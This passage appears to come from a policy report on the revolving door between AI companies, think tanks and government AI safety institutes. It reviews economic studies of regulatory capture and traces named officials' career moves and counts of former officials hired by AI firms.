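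Lawyers who left for law firms had obtained larger sums than their colleagues in cases that involved money, but did not otherwise differ from them. The result was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. An increase in a firm's specialisation from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. This fits the skill-signalling account, because a firm that defends clients against the SEC wants lawyers who know how to build a strong case against those clients.

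To account for the possibility that better lawyers win more money and get better job offers without extra effort, deHaan and colleagues controlled for experience and for a degree from an elite law school, and the pattern remained. They also point out that talent alone should have made the leavers tougher whichever kind of firm they joined, but only those who joined specialist firms were tougher. Whether the cause was talent or effort, the public got tougher enforcement from these lawyers while they stayed.

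This does not contradict the patent study, because deHaan and colleagues mostly measured how lawyers treated defendants in general, while Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how examiners treated one future employer compared with others. An SEC lawyer could be hard on nearly everybody and still ease off in the few cases that mattered to their next job. deHaan and colleagues looked for such exceptions, for example in a lawyer's last year at the SEC, and mostly found none. The published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), reports some evidence of softer treatment by lawyers based in Washington, and in cases where the defending firm employed more former SEC lawyers. The second exception involves former SEC lawyers already at the firm, so it could arise even if the SEC lawyer in charge of the case never wanted to leave.

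The larger weakness is that the data only include cases in which the SEC filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to help a company could drop the investigation, and the SEC does not publish the names of those it investigated without charging. deHaan and colleagues tested for this indirectly by comparing cases that had heavy press coverage with other cases. Quietly dropping a heavily covered case would be hard, so a favour would have to take the form of milder charges. They found no difference between the two groups. Michael Smallberg, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told The New York Times that he had no quarrel with the findings but added, "I don't think a single study could possibly track all the ways" the revolving door might affect the SEC.

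*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) has a much larger sample but a much less precise test. It used the careers of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators, taken from CVs posted on a professional networking site. According to the economist Cochrane (2014), about 10% of the sample moved between regulation and industry each year, in one direction or the other, and this flow had doubled since the financial crisis.

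Lucca and colleagues compared these flows with enforcement in different states. When enforcement was intense, more people left regulation and more joined it, though departures rose much less than arrivals. If banks used jobs to reward lenient regulators, one would expect more people to leave for industry when enforcement was slack. Lucca and colleagues therefore read the results as evidence against such rewards and for "regulatory schooling", in which regulators learn the rules and banks later pay for that knowledge. Banks presumably need it most when enforcement is strict.

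The flows fit that reading, but they cannot rule out favours, because the test does not link individual regulators' decisions to the banks that later hired them. If many honest experts left in a strict year, they would hide a few who had done favours. People who post their CVs online may also be unusually interested in changing jobs. The retention figures are more reliable. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of people who started in regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008, and that the most educated tended to leave soonest.

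### What a contact is worth

Former officials also sell access to old colleagues. This access is hard to separate from expertise because most people acquire both in the same job. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates them by looking at what happens when a US senator leaves office. A lobbyist who once worked for that senator loses a contact in power but still knows as much about law and procedure as before.

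Blanes i Vidal and colleagues' *The Power of K Street* (2011) finds that lobbyists who once worked for a US senator lose 24% of their revenue when that senator leaves office, or about $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist's practice. The fall is immediate, lasts at least three years, and is larger when the senator was more senior. Many of these lobbyists evidently struggle to replace the contact, and they become more likely to leave lobbying altogether.

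The former staffers' revenue dropped sharply just after the senator left. If weak senators had hired weak staff and both were already in decline, revenue would have fallen gradually. The drop also appears in a small group of unexpected departures, according to an early version of the study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010). Clients had no time to move their business before these departures.

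The 24% measures what clients pay for access, and clients may overestimate what access achieves. Draca (2012) writes in *The revolving door* that he and his colleagues have no direct evidence that clients get anything in return, though he thinks it unlikely that they would keep paying for nothing. The other 76% is not all payment for expertise either, because a former Senate aide usually knows many people besides one senator.

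Evidence from Japan comes closer to showing what the employer gains. Incerti used official records of the first job that every retiring civil servant took between 2009 and 2019, about 12,400 placements. He matched each company that hired a former official with similar companies that had not, and compared how their government loans changed afterwards. The hiring companies' loans grew by roughly 3 billion yen more by the second and third years, but the difference had disappeared by the fifth. Only officials from the finance ministry and the economy and trade ministry, which have the most control over public lending and industrial policy, brought this benefit.

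The timing makes pure coincidence less likely, and the two groups' loans had not been moving apart before the hire. But the results are less firm than the patent study's. When Incerti required companies to match over two years before the hire instead of one, there were fewer suitable pairs and the overall effect was no longer statistically significant, though the immediate effect for the two powerful ministries remained. He also looked at 47 newspaper announcements of senior hires. Share prices rose by about 2.2% on the day of the announcement when the former official took a job inside the company, but hardly moved when the official became a board director. Investors apparently expected former officials to be more useful in a job inside the company than on its board.

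About half of the officials went to nonprofits or public corporations, so the Japanese study is unusually relevant to think tanks. Nonprofits with former officials in leadership posts received larger government contracts, by around 50 million yen, when there was no competitive bidding. Incerti then examined the first digits of contract values. In many sets of ordinary financial figures, 1 is the most common leading digit and 9 the rarest, in proportions known as Benford's law. Accountants treat large departures from these proportions as a warning of invented or arranged prices. Contracts with competitive bidding followed the law closely, but negotiated contracts with nonprofits that employed former officials did not.

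Japanese officials may not join organisations they directly dealt with for two years after retiring. Incerti found an effect on contracts from the total number of former officials on staff when the ministry awarded the contract, but none from the jobs officials took immediately after leaving. He suggests that some officials wait out the two years and then use their connections. He also suggests that only senior people may be able to influence a contract, since the staff figures cover only directors. If waiting is the explanation, the two-year restriction delayed the advantage but did not remove it.

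Hiring a former official does not necessarily cost the public money. One earlier study that Incerti reviews found that Korean universities employing former officials received more grants. Another found that Brazilian medical suppliers that hired former officials offered the government lower prices. Expertise could explain the lower prices, since a supplier that understands public purchasing may waste less. Expertise is a weaker explanation in Japan, where Incerti's interviewees often thought that former officials lacked technical and managerial skill and valued them for their connections.

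### What carries over to AI testing

AI testers resemble credit analysts more than patent examiners, because a rating agency judges a borrower but cannot forbid the loan, and the institutes likewise cannot block a model's release. The method that Cornaggia and colleagues used would also be the easiest to copy. If UK AISI and CAISI both tested a model, and one reported milder results whenever its lead tester later joined the developer, the difference would be a sign of favouritism. But both institutes would have to run comparable tests and publish the results, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

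Researchers would also need a measure of quality comparable to citations in the patent study. A report might list few faults because the tester was lenient or because the model was safe. Researchers could record the faults outsiders found after release, then check whether testers had missed more of them in the models of companies they later joined than in other companies' models. This would take time, and the oldest institute opened only in November 2023.

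The small number of tests is probably the greatest obstacle. Suppose that models pass some test 65% of the time, and that favouritism adds 8.5 points, as in the patent office. Researchers would need about 460 independent results for future employers and another 460 for other companies to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of statistical significance. With 20 results in each group, they would have the same chance only if favouritism raised the pass rate from 65% to about 97%. A study of today's institutes that found no favouritism would therefore be very weak evidence against it, and a single suspicious report would be equally weak evidence for it.

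Most of this research also concerns people leaving government, while many AI testers came to government from the companies. The best direct evidence on arrivals is a small part of the SEC study. deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers who had joined from private law firms with other SEC lawyers and found no systematic difference in how their cases ended. That is mildly reassuring, but it rests on 195 pairings of lawyer and case, and a law firm's former associates do not usually hold shares in its clients. Incerti notes that the theory for arrivals is also different, and closer to cultural capture than to the exit incentive.

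The lobbying study suggests a way to learn more about staff who join the institutes from companies. When a tester's friends at their former company leave it, the tester still knows as much as before. If the institute then gets slower answers or less access from that company, it was relying on those friendships. If nothing changes, the tester's value probably came from skill. The institutes could check this in their past correspondence.

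The effects may differ in size at UK AISI even if the mechanism is the same. A patent examiner who joins a law firm might earn 50% more, whereas a company can offer some UK AISI staff many times their salary. Examiners' favours to future employers also doubled when law firms were hiring freely, and AI companies compete hard for testers. Other differences would make favours rarer. Examiners mostly decide alone, while UK AISI's testers work in teams, where a colleague may notice an omitted result. The company can check a reported attack by repeating it, but this exposes only false alarms, and it has no reason to report a fault that the testers kept quiet about.

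None of these studies measures what officials choose to examine. Patent examiners do not choose which applications are filed, and the SEC researchers could not see the cases that its lawyers never brought. AI institutes have much more freedom to decide which dangers to test for, so a shared blind spot or a quiet favour might not show up in their results. The institutes could make part of the problem easier to study by assigning testers to companies' models at random, as the patent office does with applications, and by recording the tests that staff proposed and managers rejected.

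## Career records: who moved where, and by which routes

AI institutes have run too few comparable tests for a statistical study of favouritism, so the next place to look is the careers of the people involved. A career record can prove that two people worked in the same place at the same time, or that someone had power over an organisation that later hired them. Proving that someone influenced a particular decision would also require evidence of what they argued for and some reason to think the decision would otherwise have gone differently.

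Dates can rule out some explanations. If an official helped a company before working for it, loyalty to an old employer cannot be the reason, but hope of a future job could be.

Employers' pages can be outdated or incomplete as career records. In November 2026, GovAI's *Team* still listed Jade Leung under two government titles that she had lost in September. CSET's *Helen Toner* mentions Toner's years at Open Philanthropy but omits her seat on OpenAI's board, the most powerful post she has held. An older biography on the OECD's AI policy site, also titled *Helen Toner*, includes the board seat. Anyone who compiled careers only from current employers' pages would miss her link to OpenAI, one of the most important in the field.

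| Route | Person | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Research institute to company to government | Jade Leung | GovAI; OpenAI, 2021; UK AISI, October 2023; also prime minister's adviser, August 2025; UK AISI vice-chair and Hoover Institution fellow, from autumn 2026 |
| Research institute to company | Allan Dafoe | GovAI, 2018; DeepMind, 2021 |
| Company to nonprofit | Miles Brundage | OpenAI, 2018 to October 2024; then AVERI |
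| Funder to think tank to company board | Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy; CSET, 2019; OpenAI's board, until November 2023; head of CSET, September 2025 |
| Government and think tanks to company trust | Jason Matheny | US intelligence research; CSET, 2019; White House; RAND, July 2022; Anthropic's Trust, until December 2023 |
| Think tank to company trust to company | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment, until July 2026; Anthropic's Trust, January 2026; Anthropic executive, August 2026 |
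| Government to company | Elizabeth Kelly | White House; US AI Safety Institute, February 2024 to February 2025; then Anthropic |
| Company to company | Jan Leike | OpenAI, until May 2024; then Anthropic |
| Company to company | Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic; OpenAI, early 2026 |
| Elsewhere in government | Adam Beaumont | GCHQ; UK AISI, autumn 2025 to August 2026; GCHQ |
| Elsewhere in government | Henry de Zoete | Downing Street, 2023 to 2024; technology department, March 2026; UK AISI, August 2026 |
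| Government contractor to government | Chris Fall | MITRE; CAISI, spring 2026 |

### From a research institute into companies and government

Allan Dafoe founded GovAI in 2018, when he was an associate professor at Oxford, according to GovAI. In 2021 he had the opportunity to take a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI company. *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* explains that GovAI could stay in the university only if he held both posts, which Oxford would not allow. GovAI's staff had already considered leaving to set up a nonprofit, which would involve less administration and suit a group whose members mostly worked elsewhere, but Dafoe's opportunity prompted the change. Unlike most career records, this one shows an effect as well as a contact, though the effect was on GovAI's legal form and not on its findings.

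Dafoe was originally going to keep co-leading GovAI while working at DeepMind. One commenter on the announcement saw a severe conflict of interest, because GovAI's research agenda covered regulation, which could affect the share price of DeepMind's owner, Alphabet. GovAI replied that it would keep studying regulation, and that its policy work had rarely judged whether there should be more or less of it. It hoped to have a board on which no one sector, whether industry, policy or academia, had a majority. It also said people would recuse themselves from decisions where they had a clear conflict, such as whether to publish a ranking of how responsibly the companies behaved. GovAI published principles on conflicts of interest when it relaunched. By then Dafoe was its president, an advisory role, and Ben Garfinkel was acting director.

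Recusal works for a ranking that someone has already proposed, but it doesn't help when nobody proposes a study because it might embarrass a colleague. However, GovAI already avoided passing judgement on regulation before Dafoe moved to DeepMind, so his job there cannot have caused that habit.

Garfinkel wrote in his review of 2021 that GovAI had also set up an advisory board. Its members were Dafoe, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, Toner, and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Toner and McCauley were both directors of OpenAI. The board therefore connected GovAI to its main funder and to two of the companies whose governance it studied. Such advisers usually have little formal power, so their membership is better evidence of contact than of an opportunity to influence decisions. Toner and McCauley have since joined GovAI's board of directors, where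 they hold two of the four seats.

Dafoe is now DeepMind's senior director of frontier strategy and governance, and he remains one of GovAI's 26 listed affiliates and adjunct fellows. Three of the others also work at DeepMind, and three work or consult for RAND. None of the 26 has a listed post at OpenAI or Anthropic. An affiliation can range from weekly work to only a listing on a web page, and GovAI said in 2021 that it expected to pay few of its collaborators directly.

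Jade Leung took this route into government. She helped found GovAI, spent almost three years as its head of research and partnerships, then joined OpenAI in 2021 and rose to lead its governance work, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025). In October 2023, a month before Sunak announced the institute, she left to become its chief technology officer. She took a big pay cut, Perrigo reports in *Jade Leung*. She told him that a public body outside the companies that develop AI systems should make the decisions about them. Her main task was to design and oversee tests of whether models could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks, along with more speculative tests of whether a model could escape its designers' control.

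Jade Leung worked at OpenAI for about two years, then helped decide what the British government would look for in models like OpenAI's. She had views on testing before she took the government job. In 2023, while at OpenAI, she co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, both listed on GovAI's page *Jade Leung*. She may have brought into government a view of the dangers that she had formed with colleagues at the companies. But ministers had set up a taskforce on these models before she arrived, and they may have hired her because she agreed with their aims, which would be a selection effect. Her job history is consistent with both explanations.

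In August 2025 Leung also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, replacing Matt Clifford. Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, reported that she would split her time between Downing Street and the institute. The adviser job covered far more than safety, and when she left it, the AI minister credited her with an AI deal with Ukraine and with AI Growth Zones across the UK. For a year, the official who oversaw Britain's tests of dangerous models was also helping to promote AI as a source of economic growth. Neither role involved private gain, but the two duties could still conflict.

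She stepped back from both posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now the institute's vice-chair, security adviser to the British government's AI Taskforce, and a part-time visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. She no longer runs the institute's technical work, so she has less opportunity to shape a particular test than she had in 2024.

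Miles Brundage, one of GovAI's affiliates when it relaunched, moved from OpenAI to a nonprofit. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that he left in October 2024 after six years at the company, where he had led a team working on policies to help both OpenAI and society. One of his reasons was the limits on what he could publish. He is now the founding executive director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage*. AVERI promotes outside audits of frontier AI companies, so his knowledge of how one company works now helps efforts to check all of them. Someone who leaves over a disagreement might also be harder on a former employer than a stranger would be. Career records don't show whether a person left over a disagreement or on good terms, unless the person explains.

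### From funders and think tanks to power over a company

CSET started in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy. In the autumn of 2023, two people who had helped start it held formal power over rival AI companies. Jason Matheny, its founding director, had left for government and then RAND, and was a trustee of Anthropic. Helen Toner, its director of strategy, sat on OpenAI's board.

Toner had come from the funder, where she was an analyst and advised officials and grantmakers on AI. She then lived in Beijing, studying Chinese AI as a research affiliate of GovAI, and joined CSET at its founding in 2019. CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* records that she took over as interim head on 2 September 2025, and she has since become executive director. She testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026.

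Toner's time at OpenAI is hard to reconcile with the idea that company posts make overseers loyal to management, because she and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. It is more consistent with Kwak's other worry, that a movement could capture an institution. But the four may have acted on things they had learned about Altman as directors that outsiders didn't know. Her career shows only that she knew people at the funder, GovAI and CSET before the vote.

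Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board until 2024, when he stepped down to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to a company announcement quoted in the discussion of Stein-Perlman (2024), *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. One commenter guessed that Open Philanthropy wanted to distance itself from Anthropic. But Anthropic later hired Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, to work on its safety strategy, according to Mathews and Goldman (2025), *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*.

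Matheny had spent much more of his career in government. *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), filed with the House science committee, records that he directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which develops technology for American intelligence agencies, before he founded CSET. He then led White House policy on technology and national security, and became president of RAND in July 2022. Anthropic named him one of its first trustees in 2023.

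He left the Trust that December. Anthropic said he wanted "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, without saying that a conflict had arisen. Trustees have no shares in the company, so he had no money at stake. The risk was that he held power over Anthropic while leading RAND, which advises the government. His resignation ended that overlap, but neither it nor a list of job titles can show whether RAND would have acted differently in the preceding months under a president with no such tie.

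Paul Christiano, the second safety specialist on the Trust, left in April 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute. Stein-Perlman complained at the time that the Trust had lost its two experts on AI safety and was choosing directors without them. The later appointments have not filled that gap. Anthropic introduced Richard Fontaine as a national security expert who had served at the National Security Council, in the State Department and on the Defense Policy Board. Ben Bernanke is an economist who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 crisis, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist. Avoiding conflicts of interest therefore deprived the Trust of its AI safety experts, because in a field this small, RAND and the government wanted the same people who best understood the risk that the Trust exists to guard against.

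Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar moved from overseeing Anthropic to working for it. He has been a justice of the California Supreme Court, an official in three presidential administrations and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a large foreign policy think tank. He also helped lead California's working group on frontier AI. The group's 2025 study informed California's SB 53, the first American law specifically about AI safety, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. The law protects whistleblowers and requires high-revenue developers to report on their safety standards and on incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

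The dates make it less likely that the 2025 study was a favour to Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53. Cuéllar joined the Trust only in January 2026, so loyalty to a company he already served cannot explain the study. He could in principle have hoped for a later post, but the law binds Anthropic along with its competitors, and nothing in his career suggests that he expected to work there. When Anthropic (2026) announced his place on the Trust, he was planning to leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford to run a research centre and a scholarship programme.

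In April 2026, while Cuéllar was a trustee, the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan to Anthropic's board. By August, Cuéllar had left the Trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei. The exit incentive that the economists' models describe for regulators applies here to a private overseer. Trustees who know that the company might offer them a senior job have some reason to avoid annoying its executives. Cuéllar may never have felt this incentive, but his successors now know that such an offer is possible. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, visible precedents like this one make an unspoken promise of a job believable.

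Cuéllar's new job includes managing Anthropic's relations with Washington. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March, and the government had later put export controls on its most advanced models for about three weeks. But the White House colleagues he knew best had served under Barack Obama and were no longer in power. In the study of lobbyists, such contacts lost much of their value once the politician had left office. Anthropic probably hired him more for his judgement, his standing and his acquaintances abroad than for access to serving American officials. The Next Web quotes a conservative friend of his, Oren Cass, who expected him to be "open-minded" towards the Trump administration, which suggests that he still had to build relationships there.

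### From a government institute to a company or nonprofit

Elizabeth Kelly's career is the closest equivalent in AI to the patent examiners' careers. She became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024. Under her, the institute reached agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, as Insurance Journal reported when she left a year later. She then joined Anthropic, where she is head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. Anthropic therefore hired someone who had negotiated with it on the government's behalf.

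That is strong evidence of opportunity, but several facts weaken the case for anything more. Kelly left within weeks of Donald Trump's return to the presidency. She had worked in the Biden White House, where she was a driving force behind its domestic AI policy, and Trump had just revoked Biden's executive order on AI. People in her position often leave when the other party takes over, whether or not they have another job in mind. Her work at Anthropic is also about spreading the benefits of AI, not the government's tests. Before the institute, she was a senior vice president at a financial technology start-up and then at the bank that bought it. That experience is at least as relevant to her new job as her knowledge of model testing.

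It is also hard to see what the favour would have been. The institute had no power to demand access and could get it only through the agreements. Kelly could have offered softer terms to Anthropic, which later employed her, than to OpenAI. But there are only two agreements to compare, whereas the patent study had about a million applications. Comparing their terms would still be worthwhile, though even a clear difference could reflect how hard each company bargained. The Trump administration later renegotiated both agreements, which gave officials with no tie to Kelly a chance to correct any terms that were too generous.

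A longer gap between the two jobs would further weaken the exit-incentive reading, because an official who starts looking for work only after leaving can no longer offer official favors in exchange for a job. The date of the first conversation about the new job matters more than the start date, but public biographies seldom record it.

Other staff leave the institutes for nonprofits. Brigit Goebelbecker spent two years as a strategy principal at UK AISI while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. In October 2026 she became the first chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to its announcement, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. The foundation supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people, and its research director is another GovAI affiliate. The foundation does not build frontier models, so UK AISI had no results about it to soften. Her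 knowledge of how a government institute sets priorities could still help the foundation, for instance if it wanted to work with one.

In September 2025 the British and American governments also agreed to exchange staff between UK AISI and CAISI, as part of a wider commitment to work together on testing and standards, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Such an exchange would spread expertise without involving a company. It would also make the two institutes' methods more alike, and so reduce the value of having a second institute repeat a test.

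### Safety staff between OpenAI and Anthropic

Safety researchers also move between OpenAI and Anthropic. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's "Superalignment" team, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. The team studied how people could control AI systems more capable than humans. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. A former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) said that by August the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of highly capable future systems had fallen from about 30 to 16.

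Andrea Vallone, who worked on how OpenAI's models should behave, left in late 2025 and also went to Anthropic. Dylan Scandinaro moved the other way, from safety work at Anthropic to head of preparedness at OpenAI, where he is responsible for getting the company ready for the dangers of more powerful models (*OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). The article links several recent departures from OpenAI to disputes over resources and research priorities. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, denied that it was neglecting long-term research.

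None of these people joined or left a public body, so their moves are not revolving-door cases, but they do affect how one should judge people who did. A government tester who worked at OpenAI until 2023 may now have old teammates at Anthropic, and a rule that bars the tester only from judging OpenAI would not cover those ties. People who move also take methods from one company to the other. If both companies measure a danger in the same way because the same people designed the measurements, their agreement is weaker evidence for a government than it seems.

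The people who made these moves shared a profession and often an office, but some of them fell out over how to do the work. Leike, for example, left OpenAI after disagreeing with its management about safety. A common background seems to have helped people find another job in the field without making it harder for them to disagree with their last employer.

### Recruits from outside the circle

None of the three people who have directed UK AISI came to it from an AI company, Open Philanthropy or GovAI. The first, Oliver Ilott, had worked on Brexit as a civil servant, led the strategy team of the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce and then run the domestic affairs team in the prime minister's private office, according to his government biography, *Ollie Ilott*. He became the technology department's senior official for AI in August 2025. Adam Beaumont replaced him that autumn as interim director.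 Beaumont had been in government since 2007 and was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. His biography, *Adam Beaumont*, mentions crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents. He returned to GCHQ in August 2026.

His successor, Henry de Zoete, helped to create the institute. He was a special adviser to the education secretary Michael Gove from 2010 to 2013 and later digital director of the campaign to leave the European Union (Trendall 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). He then co-founded a company that switched households to cheaper energy suppliers. In 2023 and 2024 he advised Sunak on AI, while the government was setting up the institute and preparing the Bletchley Park summit at which Sunak announced it. He took over the institute in August 2026, after five months as a part-time adviser in the technology department.

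These directors came from outside the AI safety world, but Ilott and de Zoete both worked in Downing Street, where the plan for the institute took shape. They may share assumptions, for example about how far a government can push the companies, and those would be as hard for insiders to notice as any that people bring from GovAI.

De Zoete's government biography, *Henry De Zoete*, also shows how easily a career produces connections. He has been a visiting fellow at Oxford's AI governance initiative, as has one of GovAI's affiliates. Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, backed his energy company in 2018, when Sam Altman was Y Combinator's president. It would be far-fetched to infer much from either link, since hundreds of founders passed through Y Combinator in those years. His investments deserve more attention, because a holding in a company that the institute tests would be a current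 financial interest, like the Anthropic shares that Hogarth sold. The biography states that De Zoete has invested in more than a hundred start-ups but does not name them.

Nate Burnikell, UK AISI's chief strategy officer, is a career civil servant who entered government through an internship for undergraduates from poorer backgrounds. He worked on the pandemic and on the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees before he joined the taskforce that became the institute, according to *Nate Burnikell*. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which the institute published on 30 November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote to the new prime minister as its two "Directors".

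According to the AI Security Institute's *About* page, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People from government now run the institute, while an investor (Hogarth, the chair), a former company policy lead (Leung, the vice-chair) and two former company researchers are in charge of advice and science. That division is roughly what the scarce-skill account predicts, because a government can find good managers anywhere but must get technical judgement from the few places that have it.

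Burnikell is an exception to the pattern. Before his promotion he was deputy director of the research unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical research and testing teams. A civil servant with no career in the companies therefore had a large part in choosing what to study. He had learned the subject on the job since 2023. A government that wanted to depend less on the companies for staff would need many more officials to learn it that way.

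The US government chose a head for CAISI from outside the frontier AI companies for political reasons. MeriTalk reported that Chris Fall took the post a week after news that the White House had forced out Collin Burns on realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Fall had spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government. Before that he had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research. His appointment was a good test of whether someone with no former AI employer to favour would run the centre differently, but he resigned after three months, which was not long enough to judge.

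## Counts of moves: trackers, workforce data and fellowship outcomes

Individual careers show which routes exist, but not how many people take them or whether that number is unusual. The few published counts come from a campaign group, an investor, a data company and people close to the fellowships. None of these sources set out to measure movement between the funder, the think tanks, the companies and the government institutes.

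### Biden officials in the AI industry

The Revolving Door Project, an American watchdog group, has made the largest count of officials who went to AI companies. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 people on 3 August. On 12 August, the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total at over 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta.

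The group searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Joe Biden and now worked for an AI firm or sat on its board. It judged their seniority from their titles and the scope of their work, and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records. It counted any firm whose business depended heavily on AI, including chip makers, lobbying groups, consultancies and venture capital firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta account for 45 of the people listed, fewer than half.

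The search began with people who already had AI jobs, so it gives a minimum number of moves but no rate. Tabakovic and Wollmann could calculate rates for patent examiners because they also had records of the examiners who stayed. The tracker leaves out Biden officials who went to banks, universities or law firms, and anyone who moved from a company into government.

The group openly aims to keep these people out of senior posts in a future Democratic administration, especially in AI policy and procurement, so it has more reason to look for extra names than to remove doubtful ones. This matters less for whether a listed person took a job, which anyone can check, than for borderline judgements about who was senior and what counts as an AI firm. The newsletter also has small slips. For example, a heading lists three former Biden officials at Palantir, a data company, but the text below it lists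 two. The group accepts that the Trump administration may have pushed some career officials out of government, but replies that they could have found work outside AI.

Few of the people on the list seem to have come from AI testing. The newsletter describes thirteen of them, and most came from defence, diplomacy, homeland security or the programme that subsidises chip factories. Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer, who held senior posts at the Department of Homeland Security, heads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. The companies probably wanted these people because they know how agencies make policy and buy technology. In that respect they are more like the lobbyists and retired Japanese civil servants whom economists have studied than like a tester who judged a company's model.

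### Officials who served under Trump

The tracker counts people from only one administration, which makes the companies' hiring look more partisan than it is. Its rule excludes three people with ties to Donald Trump's administrations. Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board on 13 February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). In June, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Ball, who had helped shape Trump's early AI policy, would lead a new OpenAI team working on policy and the company's internal governance. In November, OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had been Trump's Army secretary until September.

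A tally would count Liddell and Driscoll equally, although their moves raise very different concerns. Liddell left the White House in January 2021, before Anthropic was in business, so he cannot have favoured the company in the hope of a job there. Anthropic also stressed his time as chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. Driscoll joined OpenAI two months after leaving office. In *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, Rogelberg (2026) notes that Driscoll had pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, a change that could help any company selling AI to the military. She also reports that he left after clashes with the defence secretary, a reason unrelated to OpenAI.

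Some people are hard to classify by president. Washington Technology's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026) reports the move of James Baker, who ran the Defense Department's Office of Net Assessment from 2015 to 2025, under Barack Obama, Trump and Biden. Under a literal reading of the tracker's rule, he is a former Biden official, but he could equally be listed as a Trump official. Jessica Schumer served under Obama and then worked for Amazon before joining OpenAI's state policy team, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). She counts only if the researcher looks at a person's whole career rather than just their last job.

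Former officials also do very different kinds of work at AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff for security risks. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Counting these people as policy hires would exaggerate the companies' efforts to influence government.

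These cases come from news reports, which tend to cover well-known people, so their number cannot be compared with the tracker's total. The Revolving Door Project also lists people behind Trump's AI policy, but it chose them for their part in making the policy rather than for moving to a company. Even a count of Trump officials that used the same criteria as the Biden count would be hard to compare with it, because nearly all of Biden's appointees left in January 2025, while many of Trump's are still in office.

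### Fourteen people and four denominators

The tracker lists 14 former Biden officials at Anthropic. Whether that is a small or large share depends on the size of the group they are compared with. All the group sizes in this example are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Divided by | Assumed size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All senior Biden officials who left government | 3,000 | 0.5% |
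| Senior Biden officials who had worked on AI | 150 | 9.3% |
| Anthropic's policy and government relations staff | 70 | 20% |
| Everyone at Anthropic | 5,000 | 0.3% |

Under these assumptions, one in 200 Biden officials went to Anthropic, and former Biden officials make up a fifth of its policy team. A defender of the company could cite the first figure and a critic the second. The second is relevant to how Anthropic sees Washington and whom it can call there. Judging whether officials go easy on the company in the hope of a job would require the share of officials who had worked on AI and then joined it, since a tax official at the Treasury could have done little for Anthropic.

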